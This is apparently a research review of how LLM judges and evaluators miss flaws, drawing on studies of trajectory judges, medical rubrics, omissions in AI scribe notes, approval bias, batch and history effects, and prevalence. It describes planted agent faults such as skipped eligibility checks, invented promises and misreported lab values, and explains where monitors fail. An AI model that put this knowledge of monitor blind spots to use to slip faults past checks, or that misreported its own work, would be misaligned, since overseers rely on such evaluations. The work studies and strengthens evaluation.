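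An evaluator's weights can also change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the responses had not become less accurate. The drop was unrelated to rarity, but it shows that a detection rate measured before a model upgrade may not apply afterward.

Even an unchanging evaluator can miss a larger share of flaws as they become rarer if the mix of flaws changes. Suppose 100 outputs have flaws, 90 of them obvious and 10 subtle, and an evaluator catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 40% of the subtle ones, or just under 90% overall. If developers use its flags to eliminate nine tenths of the obvious flaws, 9 obvious and 10 subtle ones remain, and the overall detection rate falls to 66%. The evaluator still detects each kind of flaw at the same rate, so the no-memory argument holds only within a given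 kind of flaw.

The premise fails most seriously when developers retrain an evaluator on its own traffic. If they label everything it passed as sound, each flaw it missed becomes an example of a good output. At the threshold in the table where half of the alarms are real, about nine in ten flaws would be mislabeled in the training data. The next version would learn from data in which flaws appear even rarer than they are, and most of the actual flaws would teach it to pass similar outputs.

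## The view that evaluators miss what they cannot see or are not asked to check

Evaluators may also miss a flaw, whether or not it is rare, because the text they receive contains no trace of it or because their instructions don't cover it. The evidence for this view comes mainly from tests in which at least half of the items are flawed. LLM judges miss many flaws even in these tests, and those misses can't be due to rarity.

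### Faults outside the judge's view

Suppose a customer-support agent has to check that an order qualifies for a refund before paying it. The agent skips the check, pays the correct amount and tells the customer. A careful agent would have sent the same reply, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to test this, then copied correct runs and planted one fault in each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model. Given only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the correct originals just as often, because its input was identical. Its paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share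 of their correct originals it flagged, was therefore zero. On a newer version of the software that runs the model, the detection rates dropped to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

A judge might miss a fault because it lacks the evidence or because nobody asked it to look. Mohammadi separated these explanations by varying what the judge saw and what it was asked to do.

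| What the judge saw | What the judge had to do | Paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Assess the reply | 0.00 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | about 0.00 |
| Every step | Assess the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

No instruction helped the judge without the evidence. With the evidence, the instruction made much more difference to detecting some faults than others. When asked only to assess the reply, the judge still caught all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. It caught all 50 when asked to check each step.

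The same judge often missed a fault it could see. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim that it had also cancelled a subscription. When asked to check each step, the judge missed 41 of these, and in 11 of its explanations it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Asking it about the reply instead made little difference. Missing evidence and narrow instructions therefore don't explain every miss, though this result comes from one small model and four different invented sentences.

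The six open-weight judges in Ghafouri's hospital-records study showed much the same pattern on its 416 faulty runs. When the judges saw only the final answer, their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. Adding the agent's actions raised it to almost 0.5, and also adding the data the record system returned raised it to 0.81. Across all faults, it was 0.75 with the full record. Rewording the instructions without changing the evidence never shifted paired discrimination by more than 0.10.

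The returned data helped judges most when an agent misreported a laboratory value, because without it they had nothing to compare the value against. It raised paired discrimination on these faults by 0.64. Adding the agent's own reasoning then lowered detection of the same faults by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning could repeat the wrong value as if it were correct.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all miss the same faults. Pooling Ghafouri's six judges raised paired discrimination only to 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Mohammadi ran one judge three times and took the majority verdict, with no measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and all three runs missed 32 of them.

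Ghafouri also wrote a different kind of evaluator that helped more, a checker that applies fixed rules, such as requiring certain laboratory tests before an order. By itself it caught 71% of the faults, and it missed all 60 orders with a wrong medical code. But it caught all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check, all of which the benchmark's official grader had accepted. A majority of the judges caught 87% of all faults, and adding the checker raised that to 97%. The experiment can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because a run counted as correct only if it passed the checker.

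### Errors that no criterion covers

In the medical study by Farrow and colleagues, the judge receives the whole answer, including the wrong dose, but the wrong dose violates none of the judge's criteria.

The original answers came from OpenAI's o3, and the questions and rubrics came from three medical benchmarks. Two models decided which of 13 types of error could plausibly occur in each answer, and another model inserted an error of one of those types. A program then checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and an LLM judge checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment.

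On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The study's main measure, paired AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Paired AUROC was 0.599 on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from large panels of clinicians. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

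The original answer won most of its pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Rubrics often detected a failure to send someone to hospital, or a treatment that contradicted the evidence. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors they detected least often. A clinician who writes a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but will find it much harder to foresee which numbers in an answer will be wrong.

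Ties would matter less if the errors were trivial, so 12 clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers assessing each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs, but most disagreements concerned four types of error, including overconfidence and needless urgency. Without those four, agreement was 84%. Reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, so the rubrics did badly on errors that clinicians consider important.

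A better grader doesn't solve the problem. Farrow and colleagues regraded some of the HealthBench pairs with two other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were still the most common result. They tested coverage more directly in a separate experiment on existing pairs of correct and false medical answers. They took a set of detailed rubrics and removed every criterion that checked a specific fact. On the hardest pairs, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Only the criteria had changed, so this is good evidence that coverage itself makes a difference.

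As one of two remedies, the researchers added a criterion for each of the 13 error types. With these criteria, the grader detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But the criteria specified exactly which kinds of error to look for, and the grader often dismissed real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

The other remedy was to split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The checker selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all cases. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some of the flags may have been correct. If most were false alarms, the checker would be hard to use where nearly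 all answers are sound.

### When the flaw is something missing

An AI judge can check a wrong dose against a source, but a missing allergy warning leaves no text to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered statement.

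They then tested eight simple judge designs that read the transcript and the note. On the same scale as Farrow's paired AUROC, the designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness, the judge flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

The judge's instructions were only part of the problem. The prompt for the judge that Fox's team uses in production included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 16% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%, but paired AUROC was still only 0.556.

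Results improved much more when the judge had particular facts to look for. In one method, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another call then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical one is missing. This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them, with plenty of room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. These rates imply a d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes incomplete notes from complete ones, of about 1.2 for both methods, compared with about 0.3 for the better of the two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness. Listing the facts therefore improved the judge's ability to distinguish the two, and did not only make it flag more notes.

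The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list raised its paired AUROC from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. More reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's AUROC, but only to 0.670.

Even the best method failed to flag almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. When a note dropped a fact from its proper place but mentioned it elsewhere, the fact-by-fact system caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught 7%. These may be the least harmful omissions, since a reader could still find the fact.

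Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The weakness matters because omissions are common and can be dangerous. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes an evaluation of LLM recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave responses that could have caused serious harm, and 76% of those responses were harmful because they left something out. Reiter also found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission in an archive of language-processing research.

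### How a total hides a fatal flaw

An evaluator may notice a fatal error and still give the answer a high score. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question. If they all counted equally, an error that made an answer fail one criterion would lower its score by about 9 percentage points, and an error that affected no criterion would not lower it at all.

Most of Farrow's ties probably come from errors that affected no criterion, because losing even one criterion would normally have broken the tie. Paired AUROC gives full credit for any drop in score, however small, so it understates the problem in ordinary use, where there is no corrected copy of the answer to compare against. For example, if the pass mark is 80%, an answer that contains a lethal dose and scores 91% still passes.

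Changing the weights can't fully stop an average from hiding a critical failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that, for any positive weights, a weighted average of two or more criteria can rank a system higher even though it does worse on the critical one. For example, with 11 equally weighted criteria, a system that scores 0 on safety and 1 on everything else averages 0.91, which ranks it above a system that scores 0.9 on all 11.

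Giving safety a larger weight helps, but only a few criteria can have enough weight to fail an answer on their own. With a pass mark of 80%, each would need more than 20% of the total, so there can be at most four. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends calculating the score of an answer that completely fails one essential requirement and satisfies everything else. With 11 equally weighted criteria, that score is 91%.

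A veto rule avoids the problem because no number of other merits can make up for an essential failure. *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems in professional work without being prompted, gives a task zero if any mandatory criterion fails. If all of them pass, the score is

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

The reasoning behind the rule is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well someone has written it up.

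A veto may matter even more in training. If the reward were a simple total, the answer with the lethal dose would earn a model 91% of the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding more material that earns credit, so it adds "failure clauses", which cancel the credit for a whole part of the rubric if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. The model can still compensate by doing well on other parts, because the scores for each part are added together.

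In one test by Fox and colleagues, a veto caught more omissions than an average did, using the same evidence. The system checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact hardly changed a note's average coverage. Complete notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. A threshold on average coverage that flagged 2.1% of complete notes caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. A veto that flagged a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. Fox and colleagues devised this veto after seeing the results, but it did at least as well on pairs they had not used to devise it.

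With a veto, a single mistaken check can reject a sound answer. If a judge wrongly fails sound answers on 1% of checks, and its mistakes are independent, a veto over 11 criteria rejects about 10% of them, and one over 38 criteria rejects about 32%. When Fox and colleagues extended their veto to less important facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the rule also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, since good notes often leave out minor details. A veto is therefore practical only for a short list of serious failures. It also cannot catch an overdose if no criterion mentions the dose.

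### Judges that approve too readily

Some judges have the evidence and are asked the right question, but still approve a flawed output. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe although the agent had misreported a value. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the hospital record. A fuller record wouldn't have prevented those nine misses, though an instruction to treat any contradiction as a failure might have.

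In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted flaws in nearly 1,900 good answers and tested five models then popular as judges. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. In some cases, a judge identified the error in its explanation but didn't change its score.

In the same study, a rubric could also lead the evaluator to miss more errors. GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower the score for 54% of factual errors when it gave a score and an explanation, and for 73% when it used a general grading rubric. When given a correct answer for comparison, it awarded a perfect score to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. That supports the view that evidence matters, but it also denied a perfect score to 37% of answers with harmless rewording. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the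 study is a poor guide to current miss rates.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, measured AI judges' bias towards approval. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback. AICET, the centre that ran the project, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything" in its summary, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*.

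A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. If 92.5% of feedback is valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the errors is right about 91% of the time, which is less often than a program that approves everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Its d′, which measures how well a judge tells wrong feedback from right, was about 1.1, almost the same as that of a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of errors. Gemini differed mainly in having a more lenient criterion for reporting an error, at 0.5 instead of 1.2.

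Majority voting made little difference here too. A simple majority of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the errors. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges object. It caught 30.9% of the errors and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto takes the opposite approach to MagicSchool's rule, which counts a failure only if every run agrees. But a minority veto still can't catch an error that hardly any judge recognises.

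Judges can also lean towards rejection. Mohammadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. With the prompt it was given, the model flagged runs so readily that its verdicts carried almost no information. The direction and strength of the bias evidently depend on the model, the prompt and the task.

In the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, however, LLM judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with human experts, though this varied a lot between tasks. This needn't conflict with the less favourable findings, because most agreement on a typical set of answers comes from ordinary differences in quality. A judge could match experts on those and still miss an occasional answer that recommends a lethal dose.

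### Where rarity could still matter

These studies show that judges can miss flaws that aren't rare, but they can't rule out that rarity makes flaws harder to catch, because none of them varied how common flaws were. This includes the study by Jain and colleagues, whose naturally occurring errors were much scarcer than the planted ones. Their judges' low detection rate could come from a general tendency to agree, something in training, or the difficulty of the task.

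If a flaw leaves no trace in what the judge sees, the judge has no ability to discriminate, so the flaw's rarity can't reduce it. It remains an open question whether rarity makes judges miss more of the flaws that they can see and sometimes catch. Ghafouri's judges recognised most faults when they had the full record, but a stricter criterion for reporting a fault could make them miss many of the same ones. Planted errors may also differ from those models make on their own, so even the miss rates measured at high prevalence may not carry over to ordinary use.

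Rarity could also affect what goes into a rubric, because rubric writers are likely to write criteria for failures they have seen before or can easily imagine. A kind of failure that has happened only once or twice may therefore have no criterion, and a judge that follows the rubric perfectly would miss it every time. Farrow's results fit this idea, since rubrics did best on errors their writers could anticipate, but the study did not measure how common each kind of error is in practice. If the idea is right, a judge would miss rare kinds of flaw more often even if its threshold for flagging flaws never changed. Giving the judge more outputs with those flaws wouldn't help until somebody added the missing criterion.

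## Whether the same flaw escapes more often when flaws are rarer

Hardly anyone has tested AI evaluators on the same flaws while varying how common flaws are. The few experiments that come close give the model many items at once or include earlier verdicts, because a model that judges each item in a separate call has no way to learn how rare flaws are.

### Harmful sentences in a long list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, ran the experiment closest to this question. They used three collections of sentences labeled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity, mostly from social media and Wikipedia comments. They drew harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked a language model for the numbers of the harmful ones. Each input had 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or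 roughly 20 to 200 sentences. The harmful share was 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. They ran each combination 128 times on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

The share of sentences that are harmful is the flaw density of the input as a whole. It is also the prevalence of flaws among the items the model judges, because the model has to decide about every sentence.

At any given input length, all three models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when those sentences were rarer. They also found a smaller share when the inputs were longer.

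The paper's abstract describes this differently. It gives a range of 1% to 50%, although the lowest share tested was 5%, and it reports that performance peaked at 25% and declined on either side. That peak is in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Macro-F1 levelled off or fell above 25% because the models got worse at recognising harmless sentences. Recall and precision for harmful sentences both kept rising up to 50%. The rise in recall is the important result, because precision would have risen with prevalence even if the models had treated every sentence the same way.

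Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave the models the same sentences one at a time. The table shows the results on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, with false alarm rates worked out from the published figures.

| Model, judging one sentence per call | Hate speech: detected / false alarms | Offensive language: detected / false alarms | Toxicity: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
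| Llama 3 8B | 92% / 60% | 87% / 58% | 98% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% / 31% | 73% / 32% | 93% / 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% / 59% | 81% / 47% | 97% / 30% |

When the models saw sentences one at a time, they caught most of the harmful ones but also flagged many harmless ones. In the long lists, they flagged sentences far less readily. The share they flagged stayed close to the share that was harmful, and recall was lower than for single sentences.

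This restraint could reduce recall without any loss of ability. Llama's results on single toxic sentences imply a d′ of about 2.6. Suppose a screener with that d′ always flags exactly as many sentences as are toxic. If half of the sentences are toxic, it finds 90% of them. If only 5% are toxic, it needs a stricter criterion and finds 67%. Hate speech is harder to recognise, and Llama's d′ for it is only about 1.2. Under the same flagging rule, a screener with that d′ would find 72% at the higher prevalence and 27% at the lower one. So a model that adjusts its flags to the amount of harm it expects will miss a larger share of harm when harm is rare, and the loss is larger for subtle harm.

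Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest a similar explanation, that a list gives the model a better idea of how many sentences are harmful but not of which ones. Length seems to have a different effect. With the share of harmful sentences fixed, the models still flagged about the right number of sentences in longer inputs but found fewer of the harmful ones, so they must have become worse at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones.

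### Other explanations for the drop

Input length can't explain why recall fell as harm became rarer, because the inputs with 5% and 50% harm were equally long. In a second test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones. Recall fell again, but the inputs got longer as the share of harmful sentences fell, so either change could have caused the drop.

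The prompt also told the models to output nothing if they were unsure. This rule was the same at every prevalence, and the prompt for single sentences had a similar one ("If unsure, output no"), so the rule can't have produced the trend by itself. But it could have made the trend steeper, because a model with doubts about the only two suspicious sentences in a list might take the rule to mean it should return an empty answer. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report no results without the rule.

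Harmful neighbours may also change how a sentence reads. "They should all go home" sounds more hostile among insults than among remarks about the weather. A model might therefore flag more borderline sentences in an abusive list, whether or not it expects more harm. The experiment can't separate this effect from a change in expectations.

The models are also small and date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the best current ones. Qwen and Mistral showed the same pattern in inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, which extends the finding to longer texts but not to stronger models. Harm was also never very rare. Even at 5%, an input with 200 sentences contained ten harmful ones, which is far more frequent than one catastrophic answer in 100,000.

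This is fair evidence that small models miss more of the same harmful sentences when those sentences are rarer among the items in a single call. It doesn't contradict the argument that rarity has no effect on the miss rate when each output is evaluated in its own call.

### Earlier answers as a guide to the next

The answers in a language model's prompt, as well as the items, can lead it to expect a particular answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, when given a few worked examples of a task, favoured answers that appeared often among the examples or near the end of the prompt. If nine of ten examples say "harmless", such a model will lean towards "harmless" for the next item. To measure this bias, the researchers gave the model an input with no content and checked which answer it favoured.

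Later models still had such biases. *Beyond Performance* (2024) proposed a correction that uses the examples already in the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, it worked much better than earlier corrections, but considerable bias remained on some tasks.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which giving the examples in a prompt random labels often made little difference to accuracy. It also cites a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that larger models can follow deliberately reversed labels. So a stronger model may be more responsive to a run of "harmless" labels. But such a run can't explain Ghorbanpour and Fraser's result, because half of the examples in their prompts were harmful however common harmful items were in the list.

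Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how earlier verdicts affected the judgments of twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged 63 items, each in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. Approvals made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the earlier answers. The earlier answers were correct, so a history with 90% approvals resembled a session in which flaws were rare.

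In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's usual verdict changed. The paper's formula and its examples of changed verdicts show that the overall drift was towards "yes", although Temkit describes it as towards "no". The formula subtracts the rate of a given answer in the fresh conversation from its rate after the history. After histories of mostly rejections, the result for "no" was negative, so the models rejected less often than in the fresh conversation.

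| Earlier answers | Average change in approvals, compared with a fresh conversation |
|---|---|
| 90% approvals | +5 percentage points |
| 50% approvals | +10 percentage points |
| 10% approvals | +11 percentage points |

Any history made the models more approving, but a history in which flaws were rare had the smallest effect. The low-prevalence effect seen in people would predict that it had the largest. The pattern looks more like Levari's finding with blue dots, where people became readier to report a target as targets became rarer. These are averages over slightly different sets of items, so small differences between them mean little.

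The changes also depended on how clear the case was. According to the coefficients in Temkit's statistical model, approval of borderline items rose by about 4 points after mostly approvals, 16 after a balanced history and 21 after mostly rejections. Approval of clearly bad items rose by only 0.3 points after mostly approvals. That is reassuring about obvious flaws, but it is weaker evidence about serious flaws that are not obvious, such as a wrong dose in a page of good advice.

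In Temkit's experiment, histories with more approvals also contained better items. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* found that these two factors have opposite effects, and the comparison with better items seems to have had the stronger effect for Temkit. But in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists, there were fewer detections when the neighbouring items were harmless. The two studies used different models, tasks and answer formats, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the direction.

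### Many items in one prompt

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study in which grading 25 to 100 items in one prompt cut token costs by more than 80% and reduced accuracy by less than two points. The paper's own experiment shows that many verdicts can change even when accuracy changes little.

Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated 2,000 social-media comments for harm, first alone and then in random batches of 25. Moving a comment to a different random batch changed 13% to 16% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the labels on the items or rewording the instructions, changed at most 7% of them. Yet the models' AUROC differed by no more than 0.033 between single comments and batches.

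Some models also flagged far fewer comments in batches than when they saw each comment alone. Gemma-4's rate fell from 49% to 31%, and Granite's from 59% to 43%. Both models ranked the comments slightly better in batches, so the drop came from a stricter criterion for flagging, not a weaker ability to recognise harm. Three of four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 percentage points. But GLM-4 flagged the same share either way, and Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches.

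Part of the influence came from the model's own earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar stopped the model partway through a batch, lowered every verdict it had already written by one level, and let it continue. This changed 8% to 54% of the next decisions, depending on the model and task. Shuffling the same verdicts changed 5% to 19%. The model was therefore responding at least partly to how harsh the earlier verdicts were.

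None of this shows that rarity causes misses, because random batches contain the same mix of harmful and harmless comments on average. In a smaller study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar placed borderline comments among either harmless or harmful ones. They found that the surrounding comments affected most models, but in their brief account they don't report whether harmless ones made the models flag more or less, which is the comparison needed here.

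A model may not adjust its criterion to match how common harm is in the batch. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) compared the probabilities five models gave for 80 recorded sessions involving the same product, either in 80 separate calls or in one. Between 11% and 30% of the difference between the two methods was a single shift shared by all 80 answers. This shift was almost unrelated to the real rate for that product, with rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.01.

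Judging items in a shared call can thus make a model's judgments of all of them more or less favourable for reasons unrelated to prevalence. However, the task differs from screening because these models had to predict behaviour from indirect signs, whereas a model screening for insults can count them in the text.

### Judges that keep to their own standard

A judge that pays little attention to its context would probably not develop a low-prevalence effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that safety judges can respond weakly to context. Besides adding background information, the study changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions to 13 judges. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, following the new definitions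 would have meant changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

Removing the definition barely changed the judges' accuracy. They were evidently applying a standard learned in training, which happened to match the original definition.

The researchers then kept the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". The judges became more than twice as responsive to the new definitions. So they had understood the rules, but the words "safe" and "unsafe" had led them to apply their old standard.

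This counts against the idea that a safety judge will easily pass a dangerous output after a run of harmless ones. But the study changed definitions and background facts, not the share of unsafe items, and a judge that ignores an instruction could still be influenced by its own earlier answers. The result may also apply less to evaluators that look for wrong doses or software bugs, since their instructions needn't mention safety.

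If a judge saw few flaws in training and so learned too strict a criterion for flagging, telling it that misses are very harmful may not loosen that criterion much.

### Machines that search pictures

People who search for rare targets miss some of them because they stop looking too soon. A model could likewise stop too soon by reasoning less before it answers. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave classic visual search tasks to models that can read images and counted their reasoning tokens as a rough substitute for the time a person takes.

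In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters in the picture, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right only 50% and 54% of the time. They raised almost no false alarms, so they must have missed nearly all the red Ts. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

People take about 26 milliseconds per additional letter when there is no target and 9 when there is one, because they must check most of the picture to rule a target out. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Opus 4.8 also used more tokens on pictures with a target, but it produced so few in either case that the comparison means little. Wick suggests that the models may work to confirm a target they have found but stop early once they decide to answer "no".

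That explanation doesn't fit all of the results. When every letter was black and the target was a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 extra tokens per letter on pictures without a target and 3.8 on pictures with one. People also show a larger increase per letter when the target is absent. The models didn't always err towards "no" either. Opus 4.8 wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 cases when asked whether a picture of vertical bars contained a tilted one.

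Wick did not vary prevalence. Half of the pictures in these tasks contained a target, and the models saw each picture in a separate call, so they had no run of empty pictures to learn from. The experiments show that a model can miss most of its targets even when targets are common, and that newer models have largely overcome this in simple displays. They did not test whether a model would search less thoroughly after a thousand empty pictures.

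### An experiment that would settle it

No one seems to have published a test in which a current frontier model reviews the same flaws at several prevalences, including very low ones, with everything else unchanged. Such a test is feasible, and in one respect it is easier with models than with people. An experimenter can save a model's session after 1,000 outputs and restart from that point for each new test case, while a radiologist who has read 1,000 mammograms can't keep returning to the same state of mind.

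The experimenter would collect 1,000 outputs for the session and make two versions of each, one sound and one with a single serious flaw. The two versions should differ by no more than a number or a short phrase. The experimenter could then set the prevalence of flaws at 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% by choosing which version of each output to show, while keeping the length, topics and order almost exactly the same. This would avoid the main weakness of tests that make flaws sparser by adding text.

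Another 200 flawed outputs and their 200 sound versions would serve as test cases. Each would appear alone at the end of a copy of the session, so the test cases and their position would be the same at every prevalence. The sound versions would supply the false alarm rate. With 200 flawed cases, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, and a better chance if the analysis compared each case with itself across prevalences. Using several sessions in different orders would guard against a result that depended on one sequence.

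The evaluator would judge the test cases under four conditions:

- in a separate call, with no information about other outputs;
- in a separate call whose instructions state the prevalence;
- at the end of a session in which it had judged the 1,000 earlier outputs and could see its own verdicts;
- at the end of a session in which it had also learned, after each verdict, whether it was right.

The separate calls without information about how common flaws are serve mainly as a baseline, because nothing in them would vary with prevalence. The experiment therefore also needs to test whether evaluators learn during training to pass flaws. The experimenter could train several copies of one model on the same flawed examples, but with a different number of sound ones for each, then test every copy in separate calls.

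The three views predict different results:

| Change | Evaluators trained on few flaws learn to pass them | Rarity brings false alarms, not misses | Evaluators miss what they can't see or aren't asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws become rarer in training | More misses | No prediction, since the view takes the evaluator as given | No change |
| Flaws become rarer in use, with separate calls | No change | No change | No change |
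| Flaws become rarer within a session | More misses, if the model learns from a session as it does from training | No change, if earlier outputs have no influence | No change |
| The evaluator gets the missing evidence or criterion | Little change | Little change | Far fewer misses at every prevalence |

If misses rose within a session, the signal detection measures would show whether d′ had fallen or the criterion had become stricter, as it does in people who search for rare targets.

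Testing with and without feedback would allow a further comparison with people, because feedback usually makes their criterion for flagging a flaw stricter. A model with the human pattern should miss more rare flaws with feedback than without it. Without feedback, it might even flag a larger share of borderline flaws as they became rarer, as Temkit's results hint. The test cases should therefore include obvious flaws, subtle ones, and some that leave no trace in what the evaluator reads. If prevalence appeared to affect the evaluator's ability to recognise flaws that leave no trace, that would point to a mistake in the experiment.

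## Injected targets in human screening

If people miss rare targets because they have learned to expect none, adding artificial targets should help. Airports already add them to the images that security officers screen. Whoever inserts these injected targets knows where they are, and so can also count how many the officers miss.

### Artificial weapons in real luggage

Threat image projection is software in airport X-ray machines that occasionally merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the officer reports the weapon, the software immediately displays a message that it was artificial. It also records how many of these threats each officer detects. For luggage that officers never see directly, it can instead show a ready-made image of a whole bag with a threat inside.

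Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise hardly ever learn how well they are doing. According to the US Transportation Security Administration's web page *Threat Image Projection*, the daily tests keep officers attentive and let the agency evaluate each of them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, officers at many airports whose detection rate for injected threats falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

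A score based on a few dozen projected threats is too noisy to assess an individual officer. If an officer who detects 88% of them in the long run sees 50 in a month, that month's score could easily be anywhere from 79% to 97% by chance alone. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling enough data for a proper statistical analysis and using a large library of threats that represents the items officers are supposed to find.

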